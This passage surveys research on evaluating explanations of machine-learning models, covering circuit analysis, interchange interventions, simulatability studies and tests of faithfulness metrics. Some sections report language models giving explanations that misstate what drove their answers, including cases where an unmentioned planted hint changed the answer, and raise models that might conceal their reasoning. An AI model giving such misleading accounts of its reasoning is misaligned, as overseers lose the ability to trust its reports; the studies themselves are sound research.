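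Friedman and colleagues think that simplifications based on more varied data might reduce some of the gaps. They simplified only one component at a time, and expect that simplifying a whole circuit could widen the gaps.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

Two incompatible explanations can both pass a causal test. For example, the logical function XOR returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. A network could compute it as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". The intermediate steps differ, but the outputs are always the same. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR perfectly, then searched it exhaustively for explanations.

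An initial search for circuits that could compute XOR on their own found 85. On average, there were 535.8 ways to assign logical operations to a circuit's neurons that fitted the activations, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that held its intermediate results. The test for this is an interchange intervention:

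1. Run the network on two different inputs.
2. Take the neurons that supposedly hold an intermediate result, such as "a or b", and copy their activations from the second run into the first.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Interchange intervention accuracy, despite its name, measures how often a network and the algorithm proposed to explain it agree after an intervention. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in a network with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

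XOR is an extreme case, because it has only four possible inputs and the network makes no errors that could help distinguish between the explanations. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. But as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a bigger network that recognised handwritten zeros and ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

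Networks may spread an intermediate result over many neurons, so researchers often apply a mathematical transformation, called an alignment map, to the activations before the swap and reverse it afterwards. They train the map to make the network match the algorithm as often as possible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved the more general result that if the map can be as complex as necessary, any algorithm for a task can be matched to almost any network that performs the task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a complex enough map can rearrange them to suit any algorithm.

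Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than their proof by including networks that could not perform the task. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should predict "Juana". The candidate algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to pick the answer. With a complex map, it matched Pythia language models perfectly even when their weights were random, so a perfect score is no evidence that a network has learned the algorithm. With linear maps, the match came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

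Allowing only linear maps is therefore one way to decide which explanations count. This is justified only if networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes do not. Research on probes faced the same difficulty because a simple probe may miss information and a complex one may learn the task itself. The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new kinds of input. But the maps for random networks succeeded on examples they had not been trained on, so testing on ordinary held-out data is not a sufficient safeguard.

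Another restriction is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that this still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to show that the parts of the network it leaves out have no effect.

Some researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that searching for alignment maps can produce "interpretability illusions", in which an intervention works by activating a normally dormant pathway. Wu, Geiger and colleagues answered in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained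 and evaluated the maps. According to Méloux and colleagues, part of the reply was the pragmatic argument that the explanations still let people predict and control the model.

That is a reasonable defence if the hospital needs only the kinds of prediction it has tested. But two explanations that pass the same test may lead to different predictions about unfamiliar patients. If the hospital wants to know what its network will output for such patients, the analysts should look for a patient or an intervention for which the predictions differ, and run the network to see which is right.

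### Proposed standards of evidence

A real dispute shows why researchers want common standards. Two groups explained how the same network performed an algorithmic task, and proposed mechanisms that could not both be right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue for explicit rules for choosing between explanations. They require an explanation to make testable predictions and to trace a chain of causes through real parts of the network. Among explanations that do so, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They define two of their measures as probabilities:

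accuracy = P(data used to form the explanation | explanation)

fruitfulness = P(new data | explanation)

When the data are a network's outputs, accuracy in this sense is close to agreement. Friedman and colleagues' four-dimensional simplification would do well on accuracy and badly on fruitfulness. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

Penalising complexity counts against explanations that fit the data only by adding an exception for every failed prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures of complexity can rank explanations differently.

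Lan and colleagues report that a third paper eventually reconciled the two groups' findings. Both groups had been partly right, but their methods were too different to compare directly. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared guidelines and a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results. As initial rules, they suggest that researchers follow a probe with an intervention, repeat patching with several sets of prompts, and test explanations on altered inputs and unfamiliar data. They also suggest that researchers run their method on random networks to check that it fails there. Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted maps would have failed this test. Lan and colleagues present such rules as minimum requirements and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

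In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also call for standardised evaluation and propose a framework with five dimensions. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using this research for safety.

Another of Lan and colleagues' rules is to evaluate explanations on random or complete samples of data instead of favourable examples. Researchers who applied this rule strictly would have to include the inputs that the original model gets wrong. Ameisen and colleagues left those inputs out of their 50% figure, as did Friedman and colleagues in their comparison on code.

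## Studies of whether an explanation helps predict the model

A good explanation of the forest should help a clinician predict its output for the next patient. Researchers test this by showing an explanation to a predictor, which can be a person or another AI model, and asking for a prediction of the explained model's output. A model is simulatable to the extent that these predictions match its output. Simulatability is therefore a form of agreement in which the predictor takes the place of a surrogate.

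*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, people study examples with explanations and then predict the model's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predict the model's output for an altered version of the input.

### Predictors who know the right answers

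Someone who knows the right answers can predict an accurate model well without any explanation. An expert who diagnosed every patient correctly would, like a perfectly accurate tree, match the hospital's forest 90% of the time but predict none of its errors. If people who read an explanation predict the forest with 90% accuracy, we can't tell whether the explanation helped unless we know how well they would have done without it.

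Subtracting this baseline removes what the predictor already knew, but not what the predictor learns about the task from the explanation. Suppose a clinician diagnoses 80% of patients correctly, with errors independent of the forest's. If the clinician uses these diagnoses to guess the forest's output, the guesses will match it for 74% of patients (both right on 72%, both wrong on 2%). Now suppose the explanation contains medical advice good enough for the clinician to diagnose everyone correctly. The match rises to 90%, a gain of 16 percentage points. But among the patients the forest misdiagnoses, the share of outputs the clinician predicts correctly falls from 20% to zero. An evaluator would notice this drop only by calculating the gain separately for the model's errors.

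Hase and Bansal's models were 81% accurate on film reviews and 83% accurate on census records, so people could have predicted their outputs well on ordinary test data by giving the true label. To control for this, Hase and Bansal chose test inputs so that the model's correct and incorrect outputs were equally common in each class. Giving the true label would then have scored 50%. In the forward test, 32 trained students saw 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on test inputs. They then saw the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same test inputs again.

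Only two of 20 comparisons, across five explanation methods, showed a statistically significant gain in the students' accuracy at predicting the model, and chance alone would produce about one if no method worked. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11.3 percentage points, and a method that compares each input with a similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. The confidence intervals often extended around ten points in either direction, so the study may have missed useful effects from other methods. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

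### Explanations that give away the answer

When a language model explains its own answer, the explanation can reveal that answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that has to say what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The model picks "exhaustion" and explains that running too hard is likely to leave you exhausted. A predictor can also succeed by copying the answer from the explanation, without learning anything about how the model chose it.

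Hase and colleagues do not treat such leaks as a fault in themselves, since by their estimate human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. Instead they compare like with like. For each example, they check whether a predictor can name the model's output from the explanation alone. If so, the example counts as leaking. They then calculate

effect = (1 if the prediction from input and explanation is right, otherwise 0) − (1 if the prediction from the input alone is right, otherwise 0)

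adjusted score = ½ × (average effect for leaking examples + average effect for the others)

The predictor was T5, a small language model trained for this purpose. The table gives results for multiple-choice commonsense questions.

| Source of explanations | Predictor's accuracy with explanation | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Model that writes a case for every option before choosing | 88.5% | 10.3 |
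| Model that explains its chosen answer | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Model that explains without being given its answer | 81.1% | −7.1 |

The explanations with the highest raw accuracy, 92.3%, gave no detectable help after the adjustment. Raw accuracy mostly reflected how often explanations revealed the answer. The best predictor of a high rating from crowd workers was also whether the explanation revealed the answer.

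When leaks are very common, a few unusual examples can change the adjusted score considerably. If 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% still determine half of the score. The three researchers who played the predictor's role on 600 examples agreed only moderately with T5 about which explanations helped (a rank correlation of 0.29).

### Predicting answers to related questions

A predictor is much less able to copy the answer from an explanation when the test question differs from the one explained. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that outputs the explanation that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes when asked whether penguins can fly. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

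GPT-4 failed in this way on a question about Casablanca. It said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find there because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten. When asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it said no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it did not describe a rule that GPT-4 followed.

Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. Human annotators then decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied, and set aside questions on which it implied nothing. The main score is

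precision = (related questions where the implied answer matches the model's answer) / (related questions where the explanation implies an answer)

A second score, generality, measures how varied these questions are, because an explanation that applies only to near copies of the original question is of little use. Precision averaged 79.8% across GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. It had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01 to 0.02), so training models to write explanations people like may not make them more informative.

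The study had no baseline without explanations, so the 79.8% precision is hard to interpret. The models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly, so someone who knew the right answers could have predicted the models' answers that often without reading the explanations. The related questions may have been easier or harder than the originals, but the comparison suggests that much of the precision could come from general knowledge. Annotators also used their own knowledge when an explanation didn't address a question. On a second task, choosing the reply that people preferred, precision was 89.0% although the models' accuracy was 66.7%, so knowing the right answers would have helped less. But GPT-4 made the predictions on this task, and it may have been able to predict GPT-4's choices without the explanations.

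Chen and colleagues checked that their test could detect bad explanations by forcing models to justify the answer they had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But they used only questions the models had answered correctly, so the forced explanations misrepresented the facts as well as the model. A test that measured only whether explanations were true would have produced much the same result.

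### Normalised simulatability gain

The largest study with a baseline is Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. It covers 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and the procedure for each is as follows:

1. The explained model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A predictor sees the question, the answer and a related question, and predicts the model's answer to the related question.
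3. The predictor makes the same prediction again with the explanation added.
4. The explained model answers the related question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Five language models acted as predictors, four of them also among the 18 explained models, and Mayne and colleagues averaged their results. Because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, they divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

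normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, for a score of 30%. This is the net share of the predictor's errors that the explanations removed. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score means that the explanations made predictions less accurate.

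The choice of related questions largely determines what the test measures. If the questions differ too much, the predictor has to guess what information the model has learned. Mayne and colleagues cite a case in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the predictor then has to work out how the model would compare a pea with a dollar bill. This requires knowing the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. Artificial edits create the opposite problem, because they can produce records that make no medical sense.

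Mayne and colleagues therefore paired real records that differed in at most two features. They drew 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving a company, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. They also required a mix of true labels among the related records, which makes it harder for a predictor to succeed by always giving the same answer. But a predictor can still succeed by knowing the true labels, which Hase and Bansal's balancing prevents.

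Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with normalised gains ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also small. The table's last column gives the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading them.

| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading |
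|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

In one case with a misleading explanation, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. On the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts,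 and were not generally hiding a social bias.

### Why the result counts as a positive case

Earlier researchers mostly tested language models' explanations by looking for failures. They planted a hint in the prompt and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it, or searched the model's reasoning for mistakes. Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests become uninformative as models improve, because better models are influenced by fewer hints and make fewer mistakes. They instead measured how much useful information explanations contain, and found some in the explanations of all 18 models. They conclude that people should not discard these explanations, even though they are imperfect.

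They also ran, in effect, a discriminant test, replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. If any sensible justification were enough, the replacement should help just as much in predicting the model being explained.

| Family of explained model | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations |
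|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations were better than borrowed ones by a statistically significant margin. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. However, the borrowed explanations achieved about 90% of the gain. Only two to four percentage points of the 30% to 36% gain were specific to the model being explained. The rest came from information that any capable model could supply after seeing the question and answer.

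Some of the gain also came from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, they too often predicted that the answer would change between the two records. When the explained model gave the same answer twice, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, and explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%. Telling the predictors that models usually keep their answers might have achieved part of that reduction. The score also depends on the predictor. Calculated from the reported accuracies, the normalised gain was 33% to 36% for the three weaker predictors and about 24% for the two stronger ones, which made fewer predictions.

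The average gain also differed greatly between tasks. It was 42.8% on the diabetes data and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) used the same score on questions where a planted hint had changed the model's answer and the explanation usually didn't mention the hint. The gain was −19% for one model and −8% for another, although the second result could be due to chance. Explanations that help on average can therefore mislead when something they don't mention determined the answer. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case, and that they do not know how their results apply to models with a reason to conceal their reasoning.

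### What successful prediction leaves untested

An explanation can support good predictions while giving the wrong reasons, as Hoffman argued about formulas fitted to clinicians' judgments. If an explanation cites age when the forest relies on earlier admissions, only a pair of records that differ in age but not in admissions would reveal the mistake. Mayne and colleagues' design allows such pairs, but if older patients nearly always have more admissions, real records will contain few of them. An evaluator could create as many as needed by editing records, but some of the resulting patients would be unrealistic.

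Predictions can be poor even when the explanation is faithful. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's weights describes it perfectly, but a human reader can learn almost nothing from it. Models also sometimes give different answers to the same question, which limits how well anyone can predict them. For Qwen 3 32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

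### How correct does an explanation need to be?

In these studies, nobody knew how faithful each explanation was, but in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set the level of correctness themselves. They showed 200 people wavy curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes, according to whether a certain stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A heat map highlighted part of each curve, and the highlighted part overlapped with the stretch that mattered by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

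| Correctness of heat map | Average accuracy in predicting the AI | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

When the heat maps were 70% correct, participants' predictions of the AI's decisions were close to guessing, and reducing correctness to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, so the study does not show how much error people can tolerate. Even with perfect heat maps, many participants predicted only about half of the AI's decisions correctly. Of the 23 in that group who predicted at least 80%, only 12 could correctly describe what the AI looked for. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. Among those with the least correct heat maps, 37% said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59%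 of those with perfect ones.

Baer and colleagues simulated an AI that was always right. A correct heat map therefore described both the AI and the task, so the study cannot show whether participants learned about the AI or the task. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the AI's accuracy separately from the explanation's correctness, to see whether people notice when a correct explanation reveals faulty reasoning.

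One experiment suggests that people find it hard to separate how predictable a model is from how accurate it is. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, showed people classifiers that labelled tweets as offensive or not. One was 97% accurate. Another always gave the opposite label to the first, so it was 3% accurate but equally predictable. Without explanations, participants rated the predictability of the first at 3.2 out of 5 and the second at 2.1. Accuracy also affected their trust more than the fidelity of the explanations did. People's ratings of a model's predictability may therefore mainly reflect whether they think it is right.

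### Fluent explanations that did not help

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations show readers when a prediction is unreliable, using forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned SHAP attributions for each forecast into short texts of a kind that had scored highly for plausibility and coherence in earlier work. The same two language models then stood in for readers without technical training.

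The texts did not significantly improve accuracy on any of five tasks. When readers estimated the size of a forecast's error, they were right 41.7% of the time with only the attributions and performance figures, and 39.2% with the text added. When they predicted how the forecast would respond to altered inputs, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 57.9% with the text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The intervals do not rule out modest benefits. In a further comparison, texts written about a different week raised readers' confidence about as much as texts about the correct week.

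In the most worrying task, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the record of earlier electricity use so that the forecasts became unreliable. The language models acting as readers recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without the explanatory text, but only 15% with it. They also flagged fewer of the sound forecasts, 1.7% instead of 5%. The odds of flagging fell by a similar factor in both cases, which suggests that the text made readers more reluctant to flag any forecast, rather than worse at telling good forecasts from bad. The texts accurately reported the attributions for the corrupted inputs, so they would have passed a test of faithfulness to those attributions. People may react differently, and Lukassen and colleagues call for studies with human readers.

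### Judging explanations by the decisions they improve

Results like these lead some researchers to propose a different criterion. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that an explanation should be valued by how much it improves a specified decision. The evaluator must state which actions are available, what the decision-maker is uncertain about, and how to score each action once the truth is known. The hospital might score clinicians on whether they give preventive treatment to the patients who would otherwise develop diabetes.

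Guo and colleagues define three values, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose that treating everyone alike gives the right decision for 60% of patients, while an ideal decision-maker with each patient's record would be right for 80%. The theoretical value of the information is then 20 percentage points, the most that any explanation of the record could add. If an ideal decision-maker could reach 72% from the clinicians' judgments alone, the second value is 8 points, the most the record could add to what clinicians already know. If explanations raise the clinicians' actual success from 70% to 73% in an experiment, the behavioural value is 3 points. Comparing this gain with the other two values shows whether it is disappointing or close to the limit.

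The ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an ordinary feature attribution, because it is calculated from the record and the forest's prediction and so contains no information about the patient that they lack. Jessica Hullman explains in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that such attributions can help only people who reason imperfectly, by making it easier to extract what is already in the record. She adds that a guarantee of faithfulness may or may not help anyone use an explanation. The studies by Baer and Lukassen and their colleagues support this second point.

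The criterion is weak in the treatment example because the score depends on what happens to patients, so it again measures accuracy, this time through the clinician. An explanation that replaced the forest's real reasons with sound medical advice would improve treatment and score well, but it would hide the forest's errors from anyone auditing the model. Rare failures would also have little effect on an average over all patients.

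Readers of Hullman's post raised another objection. One imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the counsellor explains that the department mistreats women, she might enrol anyway out of principle. The chosen score would rate her decision as worse, even though the explanation told her something she had good reason to want to know. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the evaluator misspecifies the decision problem.

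These objections matter less if the decision is about the model itself. Suppose the hospital must either approve the forest or send it back for repair, and the right choice depends on whether the forest ignores family history in slim patients. An explanation then improves the decision only if it helps the reviewers learn what the forest does with those patients. Sound medical advice would not help them, and an explanation that made the forest look better than it is would lower their score.

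## Tests of the faithfulness scores themselves

A score meant to measure faithfulness needs validating as much as the explanation does. *Unifying VXAI* found more than 400 explanation scores in 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. Eighteen of these groups directly address faithfulness, which the review calls fidelity. Few of the scores come with a threshold for a good explanation. Researchers also tend to publish a new score alongside a new explanation method, so the same people often design both the method and its test.

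Faithfulness scores often disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two of them to explanations that language models wrote for commonsense questions. On average over four models, the two scores disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

### Images as raters

Psychologists check a measure's reliability, or consistency, because an inconsistent measure cannot be valid. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to faithfulness scores for image attributions. In their analogy, the neural network is the person taking the tests, each attribution method is a test, each image is a rater who gives the network all the tests, and the faithfulness score is the marking scheme.

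They used one network, which was 86% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For all 10,000 test images they computed maps with four attribution methods, including SHAP, and with an edge detector that ignores the network. One of the scores they examined was the area over the perturbation curve, a deletion test:

AOPC = average over images of [1/(L + 1)] × Σ [f(x) − f(x after k deletions)]

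where the sum runs from k = 1 to L, and f is the network's probability for the class it originally chose. Deleting the most relevant pixels first should produce a high value, and deleting the least relevant first a low one. Another score changes one pixel at a time and correlates the pixels' attributions with the resulting drops in f. "Deleting" a pixel meant replacing it with either the average colour or a random one.

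A reliable score should rank the attribution methods in much the same order on every image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means random rankings. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

| Score | Average colour | Average colour, no edge detector | Random colour | Random colour, no edge detector |
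|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The highest value, 0.48, is well below 0.65, and it depends partly on the edge detector, which this score consistently ranked low. The method with the best average over 10,000 images may therefore do badly on another image.

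Tomsett and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between scores, to see whether a map that does well on one score does well on another. The single-pixel score correlated with the most-relevant-first score at between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the attribution method. The scores from the two deletion orders correlated at between 0.11 and 0.77, but these positive correlations may indicate disagreement. A good map should score high on one order and low on the other, so agreement would produce a negative correlation unless one score was reversed, and Tomsett and colleagues mention no reversal. A positive correlation could arise because the network's confidence drops easily for some images, whichever pixels are removed.

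The edge detector was among the best methods when the least relevant pixels were replaced first. It gives low relevance to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that the network needs. An explanation that contains no information about the network can therefore do well on this score.

Tomsett and colleagues call their analogy imperfect and present the results, from one network and one task, as an illustration that such scores can be unreliable. The analogy also fails in a way that affects α, because human raters assess the same person, while every image produces new maps. If SHAP were better on ships and a gradient method better on frogs, a valid score would rank the two methods differently on each kind of image, and α would be low. A low α is a good reason not to rely on an average ranking for a new image, but it does not prove that the score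 is wrong.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, reused these checks on a different kind of score. They joined four photographs into a mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes, and asked whether an attribution method highlighted the right photographs:

precision = positive attribution on target photographs / all positive attribution

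For the network ResNet-50, the α for precision was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all of ImageNet. For VGG-11, a smaller network, the highest values were below 0.6.

These rankings are more consistent, but the photographs' labels now determine where the attribution should fall. If the network finds evidence for "cat" in a picture of a car, a faithful map will highlight the car and score lower. Fresz and colleagues accept that a low score may reflect a poor network rather than a poor explanation, and they advise checking the network's accuracy too. They also note that a method could get a perfect score by highlighting a single pixel in the right photograph. The mosaic score's greater consistency therefore doesn't necessarily make it a more valid measure of faithfulness than the deletion scores.

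### Diagnosticity

A more direct test is to give a score two explanations, one known to be more faithful, and see which it ranks higher. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, call the success rate diagnosticity:

diagnosticity of F = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

Pairs whose right order is known are hard to find. Chan and colleagues took u from established attribution methods, such as LIME and integrated gradients, and made v by giving every word a random importance. They generated 8,000 pairs for each of two networks on each of three text collections, and tested six scores.

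Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best overall. Write s(x) for the probability that the model gives its chosen class on input x, and R for the features that the explanation selects as most important. Then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should lower the probability, and low sufficiency, despite the name, because those words alone should preserve the probability. Both formulas compare the model's own probabilities and do not use the true label. Chan and colleagues averaged each score over several sizes of R, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

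| Score | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Share of words removed before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Removing one word rarely changes a decision, so most pairs tie. Chan and colleagues count a tie as a failure, which makes the last row look much worse than guessing.

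Even the best scores ranked random numbers at least as high as a real attribution in about a quarter of the pairs. Some of these rankings may be correct, because real attributions can be no better than random ones, as Hooker and colleagues found for several methods on photographs. Comparison with random numbers is also an easy test. A score that passes it may still fail to show which of two reasonable attributions is better, which someone choosing between methods needs to know.

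### Editing a model to fix the right answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edit two copies of a language model so that both give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one copy is edited to include the claim that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other the claim that she is a lawyer, so both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. For the second copy, it is a wrong but believable explanation, which random text would not be.

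This is a strong discriminant test because both explanations are false and support the same answer, so checking facts or comparing outputs cannot separate them. Zaman and Srivastava mostly made the edits by stating the new fact in the prompt, and used prepared explanations that mention the edited fact. They tested seven scores on four tasks with two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Guessing would give 0.50.

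| Score | What it examines | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Range over all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Effect of replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.266–0.824 |
| Early answering | Effect of cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.286–0.752 |
| Adding mistakes | Effect of errors in the reasoning | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.405–0.599 |
| Paraphrasing | Whether rewording leaves the answer unchanged | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.509–0.609 |
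| CC-SHAP, for reasoning before the answer | Whether the same input words influence answer and explanation | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.318–0.939 |
| Simulatability | Whether the explanation helps predict the answer | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.005–0.077 |

The paraphrasing score was the most dependable. It was above 0.50 in all eight tests, significantly so in five, but never by much. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, no score was significantly better than guessing. The filler-token score was the best on fact-checking with Qwen and the worst of the reasoning-based scores with Gemma, so a score's good result on one model is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

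Simulatability's values are very low here, probably because it gives only a few possible results and ties again count as failures. When Zaman and Srivastava reduced the filler-token score to a yes-or-no result, its diagnosticity on fact-checking with Qwen fell from 0.824 to 0.008.

The test assumes that the edits worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured how predictable each explanation was to the edited model, expecting the faithful one to be more predictable. It nearly always was for fact-checking, but less than half the time for the analogy task, where the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. The extreme results for CC-SHAP, 0.939 with Gemma and 0.318 with Qwen, both come from the analogy task, so they deserve little weight.

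Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, obtained known answers without editing by building tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have carried out. They used those steps to label 3,066 pieces of written reasoning from ten models. Most scores performed close to chance and did worse on longer reasoning. The best reached an AUROC of 0.70, meaning a randomly chosen faithful piece of reasoning scored higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one 70% of the time. The best AUROC for single steps was 0.59. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cautions that such labels depend on the tasks that supply them, which limits how far the results generalise.

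Other checks use a weaker criterion. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) first ranked two models by how often their reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed their answer, then tested new scores against that ranking. One score clearly separated the models but ranked them in the opposite order. Either the score or the criterion could be at fault, since *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

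### Three choices behind every score

Shanklin and colleagues offer a different account of why scores disagree. In their view, the scores test different claims about the model. They compare sufficiency and comprehensiveness with infidelity, which treats an attribution as a prediction of how much the output will change:

infidelity = average over I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is the amount subtracted from each feature. The product φ·I is the predicted fall in the output, and the rest of the bracket subtracts the actual fall. Low infidelity is good because it means the predicted falls are close to the actual ones.

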